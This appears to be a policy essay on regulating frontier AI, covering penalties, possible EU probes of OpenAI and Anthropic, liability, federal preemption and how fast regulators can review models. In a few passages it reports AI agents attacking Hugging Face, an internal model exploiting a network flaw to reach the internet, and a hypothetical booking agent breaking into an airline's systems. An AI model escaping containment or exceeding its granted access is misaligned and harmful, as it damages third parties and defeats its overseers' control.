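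- Google accepted an order in 2011 and paid $22.5 million in 2012 over claims that it had misled users of Apple's Safari browser about tracking. Google earned that much in about four hours.
- Twitter accepted an order in 2011 and paid $150 million in 2022 for using phone numbers, which it had collected for account security, to target advertising.
- Facebook accepted an order in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating it. In 2023 the FTC alleged that the company had broken the replacement order too.

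Facebook's penalty was about 9 percent of the previous year's revenue, yet its share price rose on news of the settlement. Investors had expected a large fine and were probably relieved that the company's business model would survive. The size of a penalty matters less if the company can keep doing what made the violation profitable.

The Facebook case also shows how much a penalty can depend on the way violations are counted. The maximum was then about $42,500 per violation, so a $5 billion penalty required roughly 118,000 violations. Facebook had millions of users, so the FTC could plausibly claim that many. SB 53's maximum is more than 20 times higher per violation, but its duties mostly concern documents, and a large developer publishes one framework. If a company left a promised safeguard off for 30 days, California could argue that it had committed 30 violations. The company would answer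 that it had committed one, and the statute doesn't settle the matter.

### The European cases against Anthropic and OpenAI

As of early December 2026, the Commission had not formally accused OpenAI or Anthropic of anything. It had sent each company two requests for information and received the replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*. It asked how many incidents had occurred, whether any had affected European organisations, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments.

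Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports, citing anonymous sources, that the Commission plans to open formal proceedings in December, though the decision could slip to January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing the replies.

The Commission seems to have two legal theories. An official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act applies if a model gets out and affects the EU market. Bloomberg's sources described the incidents as a possible failure of risk assessment during internal research. The first theory requires an effect in Europe, which is presumably why the Commission asked about European victims. The second doesn't, but it conflicts more directly with the Act's exemption for research.

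Timing could also complicate enforcement. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, but the Commission's power to fine developers began on 2 August. OpenAI could argue that the Commission can't fine it for conduct before that date, even though the underlying duties had already applied for almost a year. The Commission might have to show that the poor risk assessment continued into August.

Before the powers took effect, researchers and civil-society groups urged the Commission to use them "with confidence and resolve". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of those groups, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably influence enforcement for years. She wanted the office to concentrate its few staff on the developers with the most capable models. Her advice is sensible, and a case against Anthropic and OpenAI would follow it. But if the Commission rushed the case and lost on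 the research exemption, it would show every other developer that the exemption leaves a gap in the law.

The cases would also be diplomatic disputes. When the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a separate competition law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened it with "a very big price". A government that fears tariffs may enforce its AI law less firmly, whatever the maximum fine. An international body could spread some of that pressure among countries. Finland and Norway are leading a proposal for a body to monitor AI safety, and 20 other countries have signed it (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). The EU supports the proposal, while the United States opposes international regulation. Monitoring would help countries share evidence, but each would still have to enforce its own law.

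### Liability alongside regulation

Victims can sue without waiting for a small agency to act. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), by the economist Steven Shavell, argues that liability works better than regulation when companies know more about the risks than a regulator does. Liability also costs little to administer when accidents are rare, because nobody goes to court until harm occurs. Regulation works better when a company couldn't pay for all the harm it might cause, or when victims are unlikely to sue successfully.

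Shavell concluded that a combination is often best. That seems right for frontier AI, which has all of these features.

In a negligence lawsuit, the victim must prove that the developer was careless and that its carelessness caused the harm. Suppose a customer asked an AI agent to book a flight, and the agent broke into an airline's computers and did $40 million of damage. The airline would have to show what was wrong with the developer's training or monitoring, and the developer would hold most of the evidence.

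The SAFE AI Act draft would make this easier. According to Hashim and colleagues, it would hold developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Kornbluh adds that it covers reasonably foreseeable injuries and has steeper penalties for wilful violations. The airline's case would then depend largely on whether the developer could have foreseen such a break-in, and after the incidents of 2026 a developer would struggle to argue that it couldn't.

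The EU has also changed its liability rules. The Commission dropped a proposed directive on AI liability in 2025, but a revised Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. A victim has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the company was careless. Judges can presume a defect if a company won't hand over relevant evidence. Only individuals who suffer injury or lose property or data can claim under the directive, so a company such as Hugging Face couldn't.

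Regulation can make lawsuits stronger. Victims can use an incident report or audit to work out what to ask for in court, and Kornbluh suggests that breaking a safety rule could count as evidence of negligence. Lawsuits also help the regulator, because documents that come out at trial may reveal violations that 40 officials in Brussels missed. Lawsuits and regulation can also conflict, because a company that expects to be sued has a reason to write less down.

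Neither liability rule helps much if the company can't pay. American nuclear operators have had to carry insurance since 1957, and they now also pay into a shared fund after a large accident, in exchange for a cap on their liability. A similar fund for AI would make each developer pay for its competitors' mistakes, giving developers a reason to watch one another. Insurers would struggle to set premiums, though, because there has been no AI catastrophe to base them on.

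### Federal preemption of state law

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, so Congress can set either a floor, which lets states add stricter rules, or a ceiling, which bars them from doing so.

In December 2025 President Trump tried to restrain the states without Congress by signing an executive order that told the Justice Department and other agencies to identify and challenge "onerous" state AI laws. It also told the Commerce Department to develop a policy for withholding some federal broadband money from states with such laws. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) describes objections from both parties. Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida, a Republican, said that "an executive order can't block states". An order can't repeal a state law by itself, but lawsuits and threats to funding might still make states hesitate.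 New York's governor signed the RAISE Act later that December, and Illinois passed a stronger law the following summer.

According to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, the June 2026 discussion draft from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan would have used a federal statute to override state laws on how developers build models. The override would have lasted three years unless Congress renewed it. States could still have regulated how people use AI and enforced their general privacy, consumer and civil-rights laws. Trahan's office said that the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", meaning that federal duties would replace them. Its list of other affected laws included a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data.

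By late 2026 the main bills had moved towards setting a federal minimum that states could exceed. Trahan's reworked FRONTIER Act would override only less stringent state laws, according to Lau and colleagues, and Obernolte had not yet agreed to the changes. The SAFE AI Act draft would also let states go further. Transformer had predicted something like this in May, when the Illinois legislature passed its bill. It argued that each stronger state law increases what a federal law must offer to win support for preemption, because safety groups won't give up audits in one state for a federal law that requires only disclosure.

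Penalties could fall again. Democrats will have 56 Senate seats in January, four short of the 60 votes that most bills need, so Republicans could demand a cap on penalties in return for their votes.

A federal floor also takes some work to apply. Suppose a federal law gave developers five days to report incidents, including near misses, while a state law gave them 72 hours but covered only incidents that hurt someone. Neither law would be stricter overall. Federal health-privacy rules have used a "more stringent" test for over twenty years, and hospitals' lawyers apply it by comparing federal and state law provision by provision, which is tedious but possible.

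If federal law caps what states can require, Congress may set the cap too low. In 2003 California passed a law that would have let people sue over commercial email they hadn't agreed to receive. Before the law took effect, Congress passed the CAN-SPAM Act, which overrode most state spam laws and let companies keep emailing people until they opted out. If a cap on state AI laws expired after three years, a similar mistake would end sooner, but three years covers several generations of models.

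### What breach notification suggests about a patchwork

Congress has not passed a general breach notification law, so the states have set their own rules. Members introduced federal bills repeatedly after the ChoicePoint scandal of 2005, but they disagreed about how far federal law should override state law. The state laws have different deadlines and definitions of personal data, so a company with customers nationwide has to check dozens of them after a breach, when time is short.

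The differences between state laws had a large benefit, because Kesari could estimate which provisions reduced identity theft only by comparing states that had them with states that didn't. A single federal law in 2005 would have been simpler, but we would know less about whether notifying a regulator helps.

The argument for state experimentation, which supporters of state AI laws also make, is weaker for frontier models. Researchers could compare residents of different states because breach laws affected them differently. But the same dozen or so developers fall under the California, New York and Illinois laws, and each trains one model for the whole country. If the developers became safer after 2028, researchers couldn't tell whether the Illinois audits were responsible. States can still learn whether an audit or a 72-hour deadline is workable, which is useful, though much less so than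 measuring its effect.

The costs of a patchwork are also smaller, at least for now, because the three laws use nearly the same definitions and cover companies that can afford lawyers. Suppose each additional state law cost a developer $1 million a year. Fifty would cost $50 million, which is 10 percent of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold and 0.25 percent for one with $20 billion. Copies of an existing law would cost much less, while fifty different tests for biological weapons could cost much more. The case for one national rule is therefore stronger for technical standards than for disclosure.

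Congress could also write national rules and let the states help enforce them. The federal law on children's online privacy already allows state attorneys general to sue, and Kornbluh proposes the same for AI. This approach would give developers one set of duties without leaving enforcement to a single federal agency, which might be short of staff or under pressure from the White House not to enforce the rules.

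## Keeping the rules current, and measuring whether regulators keep pace

Any government that enforces a frontier safety law will have to revise the rules as models change. People who complain that law is too slow may mean that legislatures are slow to pass statutes, agencies to write detailed rules under them, testers to examine models, or officials to react in an emergency. A government can be slow at some of these jobs but not others.

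### Four clocks

| Clock | Example | From and to | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | GDPR | Proposal in January 2012 to application in May 2018 | 76 months |
| Statute | EU AI Act, frontier-model rules | Proposal in April 2021 to enforcement powers in August 2026 | 64 months |
| Statute | California SB 53 | Introduction in January 2025 to taking effect in January 2026 | 12 months |
| Statute | SAFE AI Act draft | Enactment to the start of most duties | 18 months, after however long Congress takes |
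| Detailed rules | US rule on reporting cyber incidents | Act in March 2022 to likely effective date in early 2027 | Nearly 5 years |
| Detailed rules | EU Code of Practice | First drafting meeting in September 2024 to publication in July 2025 | 9 months |
| Testing one model | Voluntary US review | Start to finish | Up to 30 days |
| Emergency | US order against two Anthropic models | Release on 9 June 2026 to order on 12 June | 3 days |

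SB 53 looks quick partly because California had already spent most of 2024 on SB 1047, the bill Governor Newsom vetoed. The state took 23 months from that bill's introduction in February 2024 to get a frontier AI law into force.

In both European cases, about two years of the total came after the legislators had finished, a wait they can shorten without debating any faster. The GDPR's two years gave millions of firms time to comply, while the SAFE AI Act's 18 months would mainly help a handful of rich companies and a regulator that has to hire staff. Hashim and colleagues consider the wait the bill's biggest problem. Even if Congress passed the bill in January 2027, most of it would not apply until July 2028, although Representative Sara Jacobs described it as "built to adapt as the technology changes" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*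 (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). The Commerce Secretary's emergency power would start almost at once, so the government could stop a model long before it had a testing programme to help it decide which models to stop.

The 30-day testing period was a political compromise. An earlier draft of the June executive order would have given the government up to 90 days with a model, according to Mondaq's *Trump Administration And House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives*. The administration shortened the period after an internal dispute about how much oversight to impose. Agencies had not yet designed the tests, so nobody knew how long they would take.

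In Congress, drafting the bill was quicker than moving it through the House. In April 2026, Representative Trahan read that Anthropic considered its Mythos model too dangerous for the public, and she crossed the House floor that day to talk to Representative Obernolte, The Indian Express reported. They published their draft on 4 June. It would have gone to as many as eight House committees, so they split it into 11 bills, according to Saxena. In July, the Science Committee approved the bills it received, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow".

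### How fast new models arrive

*The Release Clock* (Segreto, 2026) counted flagship releases by seven leading developers: 8 in 2023, 12 in 2024, 24 in 2025 and 23 in the first half of 2026, when the average was about one every eight days. The Chinese technology publication 新智元 (*平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了*, 2026) counted 8 flagships from Anthropic and 6 from OpenAI between 1 January and 22 September 2026, together an average of one every 19 days. Ten Chinese developers released at least 28 in the same period. At their combined rate, Anthropic and OpenAI would release about 29 more during an 18-month wait.

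These counts exaggerate how quickly the technology changes. Sullivan (2026), in *لماذا تتوالى إصدارات نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي؟*, points out that many new releases are cheaper or more specialised versions of an existing model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and Luna, for example, are faster and cheaper relatives of GPT-6 Astra. Sullivan found that the time between wholly new flagships had hardly changed during 2026. The dates in the Chinese article support this for Anthropic's Opus line. Claude Opus 4.8 was released on 28 May, Opus 5 came 57 days later on 24 July, and Opus 5.5 came 60 days after that on 22 September. An analyst at the research firm Gartner told Sullivan that companies also time their launches to keep customers and impress investors.

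Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* warns that more frequent releases can by themselves look like faster progress. Suppose a developer's best model improves by 12 points a year on some test. If the developer releases monthly instead of yearly, the public sees twelve advances instead of one, but the total gain over the year is still 12 points.

Other evidence suggests progress is speeding up. Kornbluh cites a finding by METR that Anthropic's models now improve roughly twice as fast as they used to, largely because AI does a growing share of the development. Anthropic estimated that Claude could lead less than 1 percent of the company's AI research and development in February 2026, but 12 percent in May and 26 percent in August, according to 新智元. If progress is now twice as fast, models will improve as much during an 18-month wait as they used to in three years. Faster progress is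 a better reason to worry about slow rulemaking than the number of product launches is.

### The work of reviewing every release

Google released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November 2026. It was the fourth Gemini 4 model in about seven weeks and replaced Gemini 4 Argon, released on 1 October, according to The Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model*. A 30-day review of Argon that started on its release date would have ended 18 days before Neon replaced it.

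Suppose Google kept up that rate and a regulator reviewed every model for 30 days:

4 models ÷ 49 days × 365 days ≈ 30 models a year

30 models × 30 days ÷ 365 days ≈ 2.5 reviews at a time

So the regulator would usually have two or three reviews running at once for one company. The next table shows the same calculation for other release rates and for the 90-day period in the draft executive order.

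| Releases counted | Models a year | Reviews at a time, 30 days each | Reviews at a time, 90 days each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, October and November 2026 | 30 | 2.5 | 7.4 |
| Anthropic, January to September 2026 | 11 | 0.9 | 2.7 |
| OpenAI, January to September 2026 | 8 | 0.7 | 2.0 |
| OpenAI, Anthropic and ten Chinese developers together | 58 | 4.8 | 14.3 |

The figure for Google depends most on the assumption that its release rate over seven weeks was typical. The rate was probably higher than usual, because Google was launching a new family of models. If the four releases in those weeks were its only ones in six months, the yearly figure would be 8 and the regulator would need less than one full-time team for Google.

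Averages also don't show when several companies release models at once. In September, SpaceXAI, OpenAI and Anthropic released four models within two days. An agency with two teams would have finished reviewing the first two models after 30 days and the others after 60. To finish all four in 30 days, it would have needed four teams, some of which would have too little work at quieter times. Companies could reduce this problem by giving the agency advance notice of their releases.

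The length of each review matters as much as the number of models, and many models don't need a full review. Google describes Gemini 4 Carbon as its model for the hardest long projects and Hydrogen as its model for quick everyday work, with Neon in between. *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* reports that Neon came just behind larger, slower models in an independent ranking. If testers had already reviewed Carbon, they could spend a few days checking that Neon was no better than Carbon at hacking or biology and that its safeguards worked equally well.

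But Google also announced a version called Neon for cyber, which it will give to trusted defenders. Google says this version set new highs on several tests of finding and exploiting software flaws. It would need a full review of its hacking skills, even though it is a version of a middle-tier model. Cheaper versions can also raise the risk. Claude Opus 5.5 costs about 40 percent less to run than Opus 5, so a criminal with a fixed budget could run it about 1.7 times as much.

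As an invented split, suppose that 6 of Google's 30 models needed a full 30-day review, 4 specialised versions needed 15 days each, and the other 20 needed 5 days each. The total would be 340 days of work a year, which one team could just about handle. The regulator would still have to decide which models belonged in which group, rather than leave that to the company.

A 30-day review before release would delay the weeks when a model is most used, but it wouldn't shorten them unless a competitor released something better in the meantime. Those weeks pass quickly. Data from Vercel, a company that routes developers' requests to different AI models, showed that use of a typical model peaks within four weeks of launch and has a half-life of about six weeks, according to TechRadar's *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release*. If every developer had to wait 30 days, competitors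 would be delayed too. Vercel's customers also switch models unusually easily, so a hospital or a bank would probably keep using one for much longer.

### Tools for updating the rules

Legislators should ask what will happen to a proposed update if nobody acts on it, because an updating tool matters most when officials are busy, divided or under pressure. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can change certain details, including the compute threshold, through a delegated act. The change takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object within three months, though either can extend that period by another three. By contrast, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill would let the Energy Secretary propose a new definition of the systems it covers, but the existing definition would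 stay in place unless Congress approved the new one.

A delegated act can change only what the statute allows it to change. The Commission can't use one to remove the AI Act's exemption for research and testing, so legislators would have to amend the Act to settle the dispute over July's attack on Hugging Face.

American agencies also now have less room to interpret old statutes broadly. Kornbluh notes that the Supreme Court has told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of the law. An agency therefore needs explicit power to update its rules. Even with that power, it may update them slowly because, as Dickinson observes, agency lawyers draft rules with future lawsuits in mind.

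Codes of practice are easier to revise. Independent experts wrote the EU's code in nine months, though it came out about ten weeks after the AI Act's deadline. The main weaknesses are that companies can decline to sign, as Meta did, and that a code can't add to what the statute requires.

Scheduled reviews, such as California's yearly recommendations, make someone look at the rules regularly, but nobody has to act on the result. Reviews can also take years. The FTC began reviewing its children's online privacy rule in July 2019 and finished revising it in January 2025. If revising a frontier AI rule took that long, the new version might be written for models that nobody had used for years.

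A sunset clause puts more pressure on legislators, because the law expires unless they renew it. The June draft from Obernolte and Trahan would have ended its transparency and audit duties and its broadest limits on state laws after three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). If a law combined this sunset with the SAFE AI Act's 18-month wait before duties begin, its duties would apply for only half of the three years.

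Useful laws can also expire by accident. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protected companies from some lawsuits when they shared information about cyberattacks. It had support from both parties but lapsed for about six weeks in autumn 2025 during a government shutdown. A sunset clause is therefore safer for a restriction that legislators doubt, such as a limit on state laws, than for a duty to report dangerous incidents.

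Kornbluh prefers firm deadlines with a default rule that applies automatically if the agency is late. Congress took this approach to hazardous waste in 1984, when it gave the Environmental Protection Agency a series of deadlines for setting treatment standards. If the agency had missed the last deadline, on 8 May 1990, companies could no longer have put the remaining wastes in landfills at all, so the companies that produced the waste had a strong reason to want the standards finished. The agency issued the last standards on the day of the deadline, although a federal appeals court struck down parts of that rule in 1992.

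The agency writing the cyber-incident rule has missed its legal deadline by more than a year, and the law set no default to apply in the meantime. Senator Mark Kelly's framework for AI would give technical and security agencies six months to define hazard levels and the safeguards for each, similar to the numbered safety levels for biology laboratories. Congress could also require developers to follow an existing document, such as the safety chapter of the EU Code, until the agencies finish. This default would be strict enough to matter but wouldn't stop all releases, so legislators would have less reason to suspend it.

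Another idea, from the legal scholars Cullen O'Keefe and Kevin Frazier, is an "automatability trigger", which delays a duty until AI makes compliance cheap. Suppose an audit costs $1 million, and the law requires one from small developers only once software can do it for $50,000. For a company with $20 million in revenue, the cost would fall from 5 percent of revenue to 0.25 percent. If the price halved every year, the duty would start after a little over four years.

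A trigger based on cost could work well for paperwork, because the law would reach small companies without overburdening them. But someone has to measure the cost, and the companies that know it best would benefit from overstating it. Such a trigger is also a poor fit for catastrophic risk, because a model could cause harm while its developer waits for audits to become cheaper.

### Regulators that use AI themselves

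AI could also help regulators work faster. An office with 40 safety staff could use it to compare thousands of pages of risk reports, look for patterns in incidents and rerun tests on each new version of a model. The office would need models from several companies, because a regulator that relied on Claude to check Anthropic's safety claims would depend on the company it was supervising.

Broughel (2026), in *A Busier Government, Not a Better One*, doubts that such tools would improve decisions. American agencies must invite public comments on proposed rules and respond to the significant ones. A detailed comment used to take time and expertise, so it showed that the writer had something at stake, but with AI it takes almost no effort. Even before modern chatbots, the New York attorney general found that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments on a 2017 internet rule were fake. If agencies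 respond by ignoring comments, people with real knowledge will have less reason to write them. Broughel also expects officials to use AI to write better justifications for decisions they have already made.

Nick Caputo, whose essay Broughel was answering, replied that Congress, the courts and the public could use the same tools to examine what agencies do. Both arguments are plausible. AI will probably help regulators most with work that someone can check, such as repeating a test, and least with deciding how much risk the public should accept.

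### What Europe postponed

The EU has already amended the AI Act once. The Commission proposed the changes in November 2025, and they took effect eight months later, on 27 July 2026, whereas the original law took more than three years. The rules on high-risk systems were delayed both because technical standards were missing and because national authorities weren't ready, according to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Legislators set fixed new dates that don't depend on when the standards appear. Companies that follow the standards will be presumed to comply with the Act, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026).

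The delay will also have permanent effects. High-risk systems that companies put on the market before the new dates will fall under the Act only if their design later changes significantly, though separate rules apply to systems meant for public authorities. A company that releases a recruitment system in November 2027 may therefore avoid duties that would bind a competitor that releases one a month later. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) calls the changes more cosmetic than real and says that Brussels has only gained time.

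That criticism applies much less to frontier models. The duties on general-purpose models stayed on schedule (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026), and the Commission gained its power to fine developers six days after the amendment took effect. The amendment also banned AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists this as the ninth prohibited practice, effective from December 2026. So the EU can add a narrow rule within months when most legislators agree on it.

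The delay still makes the Act's other deadlines less believable. The old start date worked rather like an American default rule, because companies would have had to comply in August 2026 whether or not the standards were ready. Legislators moved the date when that became awkward, and developers might reasonably expect them to do so again.

### Whether keeping pace is possible, or the right aim

Satariano and Kang's *As AI accelerates, governments are increasingly being left behind*, published in The New York Times in September 2026, draws on more than 20 interviews. The text carried by The Indian Express describes the gap between policymaking and technology as "one of the widest ever". The interviews show that many insiders believe this, but they can't establish that it's true, because nobody has measured the gap in the same way for earlier technologies.

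Measured in years, governments have reacted to AI fairly quickly. The EU's duties on frontier models began less than three years after ChatGPT appeared. The United States required seat belts in new cars nine years after Volvo introduced the modern belt, and Congress passed its first computer-crime law eight years after the 1976 article on computer crime. Regulators may still be unusually far behind the technology, but if so, it is because AI changes more in three years than cars did in nine.

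Much of the delay is political. House Speaker Mike Johnson said on 13 September that AI legislation can't be rushed. The House then had one week left before a break that lasted until after the elections (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026). After Democrats won, some of their incoming committee leaders lobbied against a special panel on AI to protect their own committees' authority (Lau and colleagues). Gabriele Mazzini, a lead author of the AI Act, complained that the EU's goal had been "to pass the law and think about implementation later". The speed of the technology caused none of these delays. Legislatures can work faster when they want to, as California's 12 months and the EU's eight-month amendment show.

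Political will can't speed up everything, though. A larger budget would pay for more studies like Anthropic's laboratory trial, but it couldn't make people learn laboratory skills faster. Governments can speed up committees and hire more staff, but they will probably have to accept some uncertainty about what models can do.

Dickinson would object that legislators shouldn't try to keep pace at all, because general law on fraud and injury applies to new technology without amendment. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, agree that law has fairly robust methods for adapting old rules to new conditions, but they don't regard this as a reason to avoid new regulation. The California and New York statutes use some of this older law. Their descriptions of dangerous AI behaviour include conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human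 did it, and that wording won't become outdated when a better model appears.

Some technical duties can last too. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) is cautious about new regulation but supports concrete security requirements for training. In September 2026 an internal OpenAI model exploited a network mistake to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI paused some training while it improved its safeguards. A duty to isolate models during training and monitor them for unauthorised activity would have made sense in 2023 and will probably still make sense in 2030.

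Dickinson's main example shows that broad wording can also age badly. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 punished people who accessed computers "without authorization" or exceeded the access they had. It began as a law about government computers and sophisticated hackers. In 1996 Congress extended it to almost any computer connected to the internet, and some courts then read it to cover employees who broke their employer's computer policy. The Supreme Court did not reject that reading until 2021, in *Van Buren v. United States*. The vague wording did at least as much damage as the technology-specific legislation Dickinson blames, and judges took 25 years to correct it. Relying on courts to adapt general law can therefore be slower than amending a statute.

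Legislating quickly also has risks. Lorica points out that a ban on AI improving itself would need to define self-improvement, and asks whether it would cover a coding agent that improves a training pipeline. Legislators who answered that question in a hurry might ban routine programming or miss the dangerous cases.

Legislators in a hurry may also rely on whoever has a draft ready. By November 2026 Anthropic had sent members of Congress its own bill, which Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) summarises. The bill would place real burdens on Anthropic by requiring testing, incident reports and outside evaluators. But the government could stop a model only by persuading a federal judge in Washington that the model would foreseeably cause harm soon, and on the scale that the state laws call catastrophic. The bill would also override some state laws. Anthropic may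 be acting in good faith, because the June order gave it good reason to want a judge involved. Still, legislators should compare the draft with others before copying it.

Different kinds of rules need to change at different speeds. Basic duties, such as reporting incidents and telling the truth about risks, can stay the same for years, so legislators have time to write them carefully. Tests have to change much more often, which is a good reason to leave them to an agency with a deadline for updating them and a default that applies if it misses the deadline. Emergency orders have to be issued even faster and are the most likely to be wrong, so they need the shortest time limits.

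### Measuring a regulator's pace

The number of laws passed or models tested is a poor measure of whether a regulator is keeping up. Suppose an agency tests 6 of 10 new frontier models before release in one year, and 10 of 20 in the next. It has tested two-thirds more models, but the share it tests has fallen from 60 to 50 percent. Britain's AI Security Institute has tested more than 30 advanced models, but that figure would be more informative alongside the number it didn't test.

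A regulator could publish several more useful figures:

- **Testing:** the share of new frontier models that outsiders test before release or extensive internal use, and the number of days until a result.
- **Incidents:** the time from an incident to the first report, and from the report to a warning for other developers.
- **Age of the tests:** how many leading models already pass each official test so easily that it no longer separates safe models from dangerous ones.
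- **Mistakes:** the share of emergency orders that officials or courts later withdraw because the evidence was weak.

The last figure matters because an agency could improve all the others by approving models carelessly or issuing orders too readily. It could also shorten its reported testing time by running easier tests, so outsiders would occasionally have to repeat some of them. California could publish the reporting delays in its first yearly summary of incidents, due in 2027, without naming any company.
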